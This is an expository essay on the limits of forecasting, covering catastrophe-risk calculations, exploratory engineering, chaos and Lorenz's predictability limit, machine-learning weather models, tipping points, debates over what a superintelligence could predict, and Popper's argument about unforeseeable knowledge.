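If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the atmospheric calculation should be compared with the upper limit for Bravo, which also held, and only Bravo's best guess failed. Before either event, an outsider could have distinguished the atmospheric calculation from that best guess by asking how each answer would change if its least certain input were badly wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had already set that input near its worst value and still found that the atmosphere would not ignite. Bravo's best guess made no such allowance, so an error in an important input would also appear in the result. The outsider would have learned much less from the scientists' reputation, since both calculations came from Los Alamos, or from asking whether anything was unknown, since important reactions were unknown in both cases.

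An upper limit on one quantity, such as a bomb's yield, doesn't protect people from other dangers. Fallout from the Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, but Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the predicted size would also have contaminated inhabited atolls, because its cloud would have been almost as large. Similarly, however pessimistic the atmospheric calculation's assumptions about nitrogen are, they can't rule out a way of burning that nobody thought to include.

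### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed itself. If *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it is not, then

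P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) · P(¬*A*).

Suppose one argument of this quality in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if this one does. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

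The correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities. An estimated 10% chance of catastrophe would stay at about 10% after the same correction. It lowers forecasts of near certainty for the same reason that it raises forecasts of near impossibility.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. One analysis, which had about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

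The collider had run for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a flaw in the safety case, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Bostrom and Tegmark put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held even though the safety argument was flawed, which shows why P(*X*|¬*A*) can be far below 1.

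*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Such a figure may be a fair summary of the physics, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is bound to be vastly larger.

To estimate P(¬*A*), Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists get things wrong. Journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower bound, since many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

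Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and write

P(*A*) = P(*T*) · P(*M*|*T*) · P(*C*),

where *T* and *M* mean that the theory and the model are good enough for the purpose, and *C* means that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity. The 2012 forecast of a collision with Andromeda used a sound theory of gravity, but its model left out a galaxy that mattered. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

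These error rates are rough, and P(*X*|¬*A*) is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. If it is one in a million in the example above, the total is only about two in a billion. A sceptic can therefore object that the formula's result is still a guess, even if it looks more impressive.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when people have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. This is a good reason to use rough probabilities in decisions, but it doesn't make them more accurate. If a flaw leaves an argument worthless, P(*X*|¬*A*) is roughly the probability we would have given *X* without the argument. Estimating that for an unprecedented event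 requires a base rate, which may not exist.

Sometimes we can at least tell whether there is a reason to worry. Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no proof that it is safe is perfect. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to the end of the world, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to cause a disaster. The physicists had a specific danger to rule out in the case of the atmosphere, because they had identified a fuel, a reaction and a source of heat.

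Adding a second argument can reduce the uncertainty more than refining the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider partly works this way. It uses three arguments: any black holes would evaporate; any that did not would probably keep an electric charge; and any stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But the arguments all rely on some of the same physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would understate the chance that they all fail.

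### Designs for machines nobody can build yet

Pessimistic assumptions can also show that something is possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer asks what known physics would let people build if they had better tools. She uses parts whose behavior she can calculate, and leaves wide margins where she is unsure. One design that works is enough to prove the point, even if it isn't the best or the cheapest. The method doesn't show whether or when anyone will build the machine.

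One of Drexler's precedents is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published a theory of space travel by rocket in 1903. His equation for the speed a rocket gains is

Δ*v* = *u* · ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. A rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket must then weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when empty, so fuel has to make up 88% of it. That is difficult, but it does not break any law of physics, and dropping empty stages on the way makes it easier. Nobody could have worked out from the equation that the first satellite would go up in 1957, or that a rivalry between two superpowers would pay for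 it.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to machines that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to control many atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers. He added that the fingers would stick to the atoms they moved.

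In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins from smaller molecules. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and that Drexler had no adequate alternative chemistry.

Drexler was right that he had not proposed the fingers Smalley criticized. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build some things to a plan, but not that they can build hard materials quickly, without water and with few errors. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency that such manufacturing might eventually reach.

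The strength of a case like Drexler's depends on how many alternatives the design has. If a machine needs 20 parts and each has a 95% chance of being feasible, the chance that all 20 are feasible is only 36%. If the designer has two independent ways to make each part, the chance rises to about 95%. Drexler's supporters tend to think that future engineers will have many ways around each obstacle, while his critics doubt that he has shown even one that works throughout.

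Nobody has built the machine he described. Exploratory engineering doesn't predict when a machine will be built, so the delay is only weak evidence against him. His claim is hard to score as a forecast because building the machine would confirm it, but no amount of waiting would refute it.

### Limits on any future agent

Exploratory engineering sets a minimum on what a later civilisation could do, and proofs of impossibility set a maximum. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's claim, Nielsen gave several limits that he expected to hold even for the most powerful AI.

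The best known is the speed of light. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this can happen, and good theoretical reasons to think it can't, so Nielsen considered faster-than-light communication very unlikely.

The laws of quantum mechanics also forbid a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Suppose it could correctly copy a particle in state |0⟩ and a particle in state |1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine's effect on a combination of the two states follows from its effect on each. Given a particle in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it would therefore produce

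(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

which is a pair of entangled particles. Two separate copies of the original would instead be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

The machine fails, so it can't exist. Physicists proved this in 1982 from facts they had known since the 1920s. Nielsen took the proof as a sign that known physics may imply many more limits that nobody has noticed.

Nielsen's example from computer science was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a huge logic circuit, given only a short description of it. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the length of the description. If it doubled with every extra bit, a description of 300 bits would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers have proved the problem intractable for ordinary computers. Computer scientists strongly believe that it is also intractable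 for quantum computers, but they have not proved it, although Nielsen said they had. Claims of impossibility can contain mistakes too, and need the same allowance for error as other arguments.

We can also infer less about a future world from the computational limits than it might seem, because they apply to solving every case of a problem exactly. An agent may need only an approximate answer or an easy case, or may reach its goal without solving the problem. The speed of light is a stricter limit. Whatever a superintelligence on Earth does, it can't affect the Andromeda galaxy for about 2.5 million years.

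### From possible to actual

Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would start a wave of space colonisation goes beyond what is possible to what will happen.

There is a fairly strong case that spacecraft could travel at half the speed of light and copy themselves on arrival. At that speed, a one-tonne craft has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules of kinetic energy, roughly 2% of what humanity uses in a year. The Sun gives off enough energy in one second to launch more than 20 million such craft, ignoring waste and the need to slow down at the other end. The craft would have to build the copies from local materials, as bacteria do, though no machine can do this yet.

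It is much less certain that anyone would launch such a wave. For the prediction to hold, there must be an agent with an open-ended goal, but perhaps not many. If 20 independent agents could each launch a wave, and each had a 10% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one would want to is 88%. The others would have to stop that wave, and they might not be able to catch up with it. But if a single agent is in control, as Bostrom thought possible, the chance is only 10%, and the prediction depends entirely on what that agent wants.

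We can partly test this by looking at the sky. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave moving at half the speed of light would cross it in about 200,000 years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. If other civilisations had reached this stage long before us, their waves should have arrived. Vinge suggested that such civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected them to spread. If each had a 90% chance of launching a wave and three had been in a position to reach us by now, the chance that none did is one in a thousand. So anyone who thinks a wave is that likely has to believe that hardly any civilisations reached this stage before us.

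This test has the same flaw as the collider safety case. A wave that had reached the Earth long ago would probably have prevented humans from evolving, so the absence of one here is weaker evidence than it seems. Other galaxies provide a better check, because light from a wave travels ahead of it. If a wave left a galaxy 100 million light years away at half the speed of light, astronomers here could see it start 100 million years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have only about a million years' warning. Astronomers have found no sign of such a wave, but they can't tell whether no one was able to launch one or no one wanted to.

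## Chaos and regime shifts: how far more intelligence extends the horizon

Even a forecaster who knows the right laws has to measure the present, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Better instruments and faster computers delay that point, but by much less than one might expect.

### What better measurement buys

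Let the error in a forecast start at *d* and grow as *d*·e^(*kt*), where *t* is time and *k* is the rate of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *D*. Setting *d*·e^(*kt*) equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the horizon:

*t* = (1/*k*) · ln(*D*/*d*).

The Lyapunov time, 1/*k*, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so dividing that error by ten always adds the same amount of time to the horizon, however small the error already was.

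If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, *k* is (ln 2)/1.5, or about 0.46 per day, and the Lyapunov time is about 2.2 days. Measuring the initial conditions ten times more accurately adds about 5 days to the forecast, and measuring them a thousand times more accurately adds about 15. Forecasting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require an initial error about 10⁷³ times smaller than the error the forecaster can tolerate. For comparison, the observable universe is about 10⁴² times as wide as a proton.

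Lorenz (1975) pointed out that chaos theory guarantees that predictability will run out but does not give the rate. Meteorologists had to estimate the rate by running simple models of the atmosphere from slightly different starting points and watching the results diverge. If errors double every 5 days, as they did in one early model, a tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by nearly 17 days.

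The formula also assumes a perfect model. An imperfect model adds new errors at every step, and measuring the starting point more accurately doesn't reduce them.

### Lorenz's limit

In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that more precise instruments could not extend weather forecasts indefinitely, as the formula implies they could. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument through Lorenz's 1972 talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the turbulence within the clouds double faster still. Motions of different sizes affect one another, so an error too small to measure spreads from the turbulence to the clouds and then to the storm.

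Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and can forecast storms 7 days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total after endless halvings is

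7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

If each halving adds a fraction *r* of what the previous one added, the total is 7/(1 − *r*) days. Under a standard theory of turbulence, *r* would be about 0.63, which would put the limit at 19 days. The limit disappears only if *r* reaches 1, which would mean small errors grow no faster than large ones.

Lorenz's limit is much worse than ordinary chaos, where the formula implies that more precision, though hard to achieve, always extends the horizon. The forecaster escapes the limit only if her initial error is exactly zero. Palmer adds that nobody knows whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have such a limit. The question is related to an unsolved problem in mathematics that carries a million-dollar prize.

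Meteorologists have also criticised the model Lorenz used. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for one division of energy between large and small motions. The division matters because the limit disappears if small motions hold a small enough share of the energy. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at simulations of two winter storms, in which the largest initial errors were in the largest features. They concluded that such errors, rather than errors that begin at the smallest scales, may often limit storm forecasts. If so, forecasters can still gain by measuring large features better, though the limit may lie further ahead.

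A forecaster's small errors come from all the turbulence she can't measure, including gusts and eddies far larger than a butterfly. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that friction between molecules would damp a disturbance as small as a butterfly's before it could grow. That may well be right, but the argument doesn't cover the larger disturbances.

More realistic models give a slightly longer limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one estimate that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days there and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

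### A month of weather, fitted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit directly using GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to make the next. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, first matching 2 days of weather and then lengthening the period in steps to 14 days. For 61 of the dates, they extended it to 32 days.

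The adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and every one of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In the longer runs, forecasts of pressure patterns stayed good enough for practical use until day 27.5 and had detectable skill until day 33. The adjustments were no larger than the normal errors in meteorologists' estimates of the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argued that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a forecast that followed the real weather for a month.

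Vonich and Hakim needed the month's weather to find the starting state that led to it, so they did not forecast anything. They acknowledge this and claim only that such states exist. Their adjustments may have corrected errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, or they may only have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. If the adjusted states were closer to the truth, they should help other models too. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

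A follow-up experiment weakened the case further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, using 36 dates from 2017. The average error over ten days fell by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting state. Adjusting both gave 80%, and adjusting the model separately for each day gave 87%. Since either kind of adjustment can produce nearly the same improvement, the improvement can't be used to determine whether the original error came from the starting state or the model. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure the 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they cannot separate real corrections from overfitting.

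These models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's argument. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the initial errors to a thousandth of their usual size. The errors grew very fast at first in models built on the laws of physics, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in Pangu-Weather.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every step reproduced the butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance 24 hours or 1 hour at a time, showed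 a similar pattern. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days and those from the 1-hour version for only 2.0, though the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to introduce errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the coarse models learn the average effect of small motions without learning how errors spread from them. This may explain why such models forecast so well. It also means that slow error growth in the models is poor evidence of slow error growth in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's test therefore doesn't overturn Lorenz's limit, although the limit's exact position is uncertain, and nobody knows how to find a starting state that gives a good month-long forecast before the month is over.

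### Probabilities beyond the horizon

A forecaster who can no longer say what will happen can sometimes still give accurate probabilities. In one simple chaotic system, each step replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error in *x* doubles at each step on average, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵ ruins the forecast after about 50 steps. Yet from almost any starting value, *x* is below 0.25 at exactly one third of the steps in the long run. A forecaster who can't predict *x* at step 1,000 will therefore still be calibrated if she gives a probability of 1/3 that it will be below 0.25.

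Climate forecasts rely on the same principle. Scientists can work out how average temperatures will respond to more greenhouse gas without knowing the weather on any particular day, because the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat constrains the averages. Some slow-changing parts of the weather are also predictable well past two weeks. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, reported that by 2013 it could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that travels around the tropics, about 27 days ahead. It could predict the sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead.

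Forecasters can predict further ahead by predicting less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI weather models do badly beyond two weeks largely because their designers train them to predict fine details that can't be predicted that far ahead. They trained a model to predict only the slowly varying part of the weather, and on several measures it beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts five to six weeks ahead. On this account, the horizon moved because the model predicts something easier, which may also be more useful to a farmer choosing what to plant.

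A model can give good probabilities only if its long-run behaviour is right, and a good short-range forecast doesn't guarantee that. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions, and some lost the seasonal cycle.

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but their Lyapunov time is far longer, about 5 million years for the inner planets. An error of 15 metres in a planet's position today grows to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in roughly 100 million years. Nobody can say where the Earth will be on its orbit after that. *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (Laskar and Gastineau, 2009) instead reports 2,501 calculations of possible futures of the solar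 system over 5 billion years. The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by only 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next, so all 2,501 values fitted within a metre.

In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of these, the disturbance spread to the other inner planets after about 3.3 billion years, and Mercury, Mars or Venus could then have collided with the Earth. With 2,501 runs, the sampling error in the 1% figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. The model is a larger source of uncertainty. When astronomers leave out the small correction that general relativity makes to Newton's law of gravity, Mercury's orbit becomes unstable much more often. An ensemble (a set of runs from slightly different starting points) shows how much measurement errors matter, but it cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares.

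### When the pattern itself changes

All these probabilities assume that the system keeps following the same pattern. Suppose someone slowly lowers the 4 in 4*x*(1 − *x*) to 3.2. The number *x* then settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, so it never falls below 0.25 and the old probability of 1/3 is wrong. This is a regime shift, a change after which a system behaves in a way absent from its earlier record. In this case the new pattern is much easier to predict than the old one, but only for someone who knows the rule. A person who had only recorded how often *x* took each value could not have foreseen it.

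Scientists have looked for signs that such a shift is coming. One common sign is that a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Let *x* now be a lake's distance from its normal state, which shrinks at a rate λ*x* while random shocks of strength σ keep pushing the lake away. The variance of *x* is then

σ²/(2λ),

and the correlation between two readings taken a time τ apart is e^(−λτ). As many systems approach a tipping point, λ falls towards zero. If it falls from 1 to 0.1 per month, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation between one month's reading and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Someone who sees both rising has reason to worry that the clear lake may soon turn murky.

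These signals give little information about what comes afterwards. The system is like a ball in a valley with one crumbling wall. If the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, the wall is probably getting lower, but the ball would roll the same way whether a shallow dip or a deep canyon lay on the other side. The signals also fail when a single large shock throws the ball over a sound wall.

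Thomas Bury and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to predict what kind of transition a system is approaching. Close to a tipping point, very different systems behave like one of a few simple mathematical types, and the type determines whether the system will, for example, start to oscillate or jump to another steady state. The network learned the types from simulated data and could then classify some transitions in systems it had not seen. This is useful, but the type doesn't tell us what the new state will be like, such as whether any fish will survive in a lake after it jumps to another state.

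In *Using machine learning to anticipate tipping points and extrapolate to post-tipping dynamics of non-stationary dynamical systems* (2023), Dhruvit Patel and Edward Ott tried to predict how a system behaves after a tipping point. They trained machine-learning models on data from simulations whose underlying conditions were slowly changing. The training data came mostly from a limited range of states, which the simulation left after the tipping point. The models often predicted the new behaviour surprisingly well, but they failed when it was too far from anything in the training data. In some of those cases, combining the learned model with an imperfect scientific model gave useful predictions even though each failed alone. Success could also depend on very careful tuning, which is easier in a simulation than in a world where the shift happens once.

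Niclas Göring, Florian Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general limit on this approach in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. Flexible learning methods that make no suitable assumptions about the form of the rules will generally fail to learn how a system behaves in regions they have not observed. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a quantity *x* changes at the rate

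d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³.

A scientist who sees only positive values will watch *x* settle at 1 every time. If she knows that the rate is a cubic polynomial, four exact measurements at different values of *x* fix all four coefficients and reveal another resting point at −1, where nobody has seen the system. If she doesn't know the form, countless other rules fit her observations equally well, many of them with no resting point at −1, and more data from the positive side would not help her choose.

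Patel and Ott's successes don't contradict the proof, because a method can make a lucky or sensible guess about nearby behaviour without a guarantee of being right. But the proof means that something other than the record must justify trusting the guess. Anyone who forecasts a civilisation after a radical transformation needs an equivalent of the cubic form, a law or constraint that there is independent reason to think will still hold.

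Even the date of a regime shift can be impossible to predict. In 2023 two Danish researchers extrapolated early-warning signals in sea-surface temperatures and estimated that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century, most likely between 2025 and 2095. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami, Andreas Morr and colleagues tried the same method with other temperature records and other ways of inferring the strength of the currents, and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065.

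Ben-Yami and colleagues gave three reasons for the spread in predicted tipping dates. The method assumes that conditions will keep changing as they have and that the system tips in a particular way. A temperature record may not represent the currents well. Old records also have gaps, and the ways researchers fill them can create or hide the signals the method looks for. These problems remain even if a tipping point is coming. The researchers did not argue that the currents are safe, and a collapse may be harder to prepare for if nobody can predict its date.

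### Whether unpredictability caps intelligence

Some critics argue that a superintelligence would be less powerful than Bostrom and others expect because there are limits on prediction. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) responds to two of them, the AI researcher Monica Anderson and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Both argue that the world's complexity limits prediction and therefore intelligence. Lawrence compares intelligence to the precision of machine tools, which can improve a great deal but never become infinite. He argues that errors accumulate as we look further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, and that reducing a model's uncertainty takes exponentially more computation.

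The mathematics of chaos supports part of this. By the formula, an agent that measured the atmosphere a million times more accurately than we do could forecast the weather only about 30 days further ahead, and less than that if Lorenz was right. But a limit on intelligence need not be close to the human level. Lawrence agrees with Bostrom that the limit is probably far above us, though he doubts that the results would be unimaginable. They disagree mainly about how much an agent could do with intelligence between the human level and that limit.

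Sotala thinks more intelligence could extend the horizon a lot, partly by building better models. He cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The best forecasters worked only part-time on many questions, so Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the rest. If he is right, they could forecast three times as far ahead without the exponential increase in effort that Lawrence's argument implies.

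People also seem to build very small models in their heads, with about three causes and six steps. Sotala describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. He could have added this reluctance to his next model. An AI might handle thousands of such factors and investigate several of them at once.

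This shows that people can forecast better than most do now, but the evidence covers only questions that resolve within about a year. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, thought long-range political forecasting was impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If history depends on events that small, a model with more factors doesn't help much, since the forecaster would have to know about the events in advance. Sotala accepts that some events will surprise any agent, but argues that once such an event has happened, its consequences may be much easier to predict.

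His stronger argument is that an agent does not have to predict everything before it acts. A chess player can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, but she can win by responding to each position better than a novice would. If errors double every 1.5 days, an agent that can observe and influence a system needs to remove only about 37% of the error each day to stop it from growing. To stay on course for a year without corrections, it would have to reduce its initial error by a factor of 10⁷³, which is impossible. Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that small, well-timed pushes can even hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle that it would otherwise quickly leave.

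Correction has limits too. The agent must notice an error in time, have some means of acting on it, and survive its mistakes. It may also face rivals working against it. Sotala goes too far when he concludes that limits on prediction hardly constrain what an AI could do in practice. Some decisions allow no second attempt. For example, even a more intelligent government might be unable to recall a gene-edited mosquito after releasing it.

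For people trying to foresee what a superintelligence would bring about, whether it can keep steering events matters more than how far ahead it could predict them. If it can keep correcting its course, someone who knew its goal might still predict where it would end up, as with Deep Blue. If it acts once and cannot correct the result, we would know only what it intended, even if we knew its goal, and it may be as surprised as we are by the outcome a century later.

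## Knowledge that does not exist yet

Discoveries change history, and a forecaster can't describe a discovery that nobody has made. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this makes it logically impossible to predict the future course of history. This problem differs from chaos, where a forecaster can usually describe every possible outcome, even if she can't calculate which one will happen.

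Popper was attacking historicism, the view that social science should predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. His main example was Marxism. As a young man he had briefly accepted that socialism was inevitable, and that anyone who resisted it would share the blame for the violence along the way. But his argument applies to any forecast of a civilisation's future, whatever the forecaster's politics.

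### Popper's argument and its variants

Popper summed up the argument in five statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the course of human history.
4. So no science of history can do for societies what theoretical physics does for planets.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible.

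Popper called the second statement decisive. If we could anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow, we would know it today. In his fuller proof, a predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, that tries to work out its own future results has to do the same work as its future self, so the answer comes too late to be a prediction. He extended this to whole societies of predictors and credited the method of proof to Turing.

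The proof limits only what predictors can foresee about themselves. A teacher can predict in September much of what her pupils will know in June, because she already knows it. But nobody knows more than humanity as a whole, so nobody can predict humanity's discoveries in that way.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a shorter version in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. By describing one, the first speaker has already invented it. MacIntyre concluded that people cannot predict the invention of a radically new concept, because they need the concept to state the prediction.

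In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguished prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. One of his examples of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's statement in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the main principles of their subject. By 1905, others had discovered radioactivity, the electron and special relativity. Sceptics can make the same mistake, because saying that a discovery will never come is also a forecast about the growth of knowledge.

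### How much the argument rules out

Popper's argument requires only that knowledge influences human history, which few people would deny. Knowledge may also influence what happens to stars. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will swell into a red giant, but Deutsch pointed out in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that this forecast assumes nobody will interfere. Our descendants might learn how to control the Sun and choose to do so, which makes the forecast conditional on what people will know and want.

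Popper noted that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. It still allows most conditional forecasts, such as predictions in economics that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition, because he counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Similarly, logic can't show that people will make discoveries we failed to foresee. The evidence for that comes from history, and the essay accepts it. This makes Popper's argument partly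 empirical but hardly weaker, since the historical evidence is overwhelming.

The premise also allows forecasters to predict much about a discovery without knowing its content. According to Mises Wire, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. In 1908 the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton proposed in the journal *Nature* that moving pictures could be transmitted using cathode rays in both the transmitter and the receiver. He admitted that the transmitter was the hard part and might require an effect that nobody had discovered. John Logie Baird demonstrated a working system with a different design in 1926.

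MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to television, because people could say what it would do without saying how it would work. The wheel is different, because it is hard to describe one without also describing its design. But a clear idea of a capability doesn't guarantee that anyone will achieve it. Alchemists knew what it would mean to turn lead into gold, and nobody has found a cheap way to do it.

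Forecasters can sometimes predict that a discovery will be made and narrow down what it will be. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists expected it to find either the Higgs boson or some other new physics, because without either one their equations gave some collisions a probability greater than 1. They found the Higgs in 2012. Forecasters can also work out limits on what future inventions can do. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency, whatever its design. The steam turbine and the diesel engine, invented at least sixty years later, are both subject to this limit.

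None of this helps people who lack the relevant concept. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of early industrialists, who could not have considered that burning coal might warm the whole planet because the science of their time had no concept of a global greenhouse effect. Some scientists had the concept by 1904, when Icelanders built their first hydropower plant. Svante Arrhenius had published a calculation of the effect in Stockholm in 1896. But the people choosing between coal and water power in Iceland knew nothing about it, so they arguably made the right choice without one of the best reasons for it.

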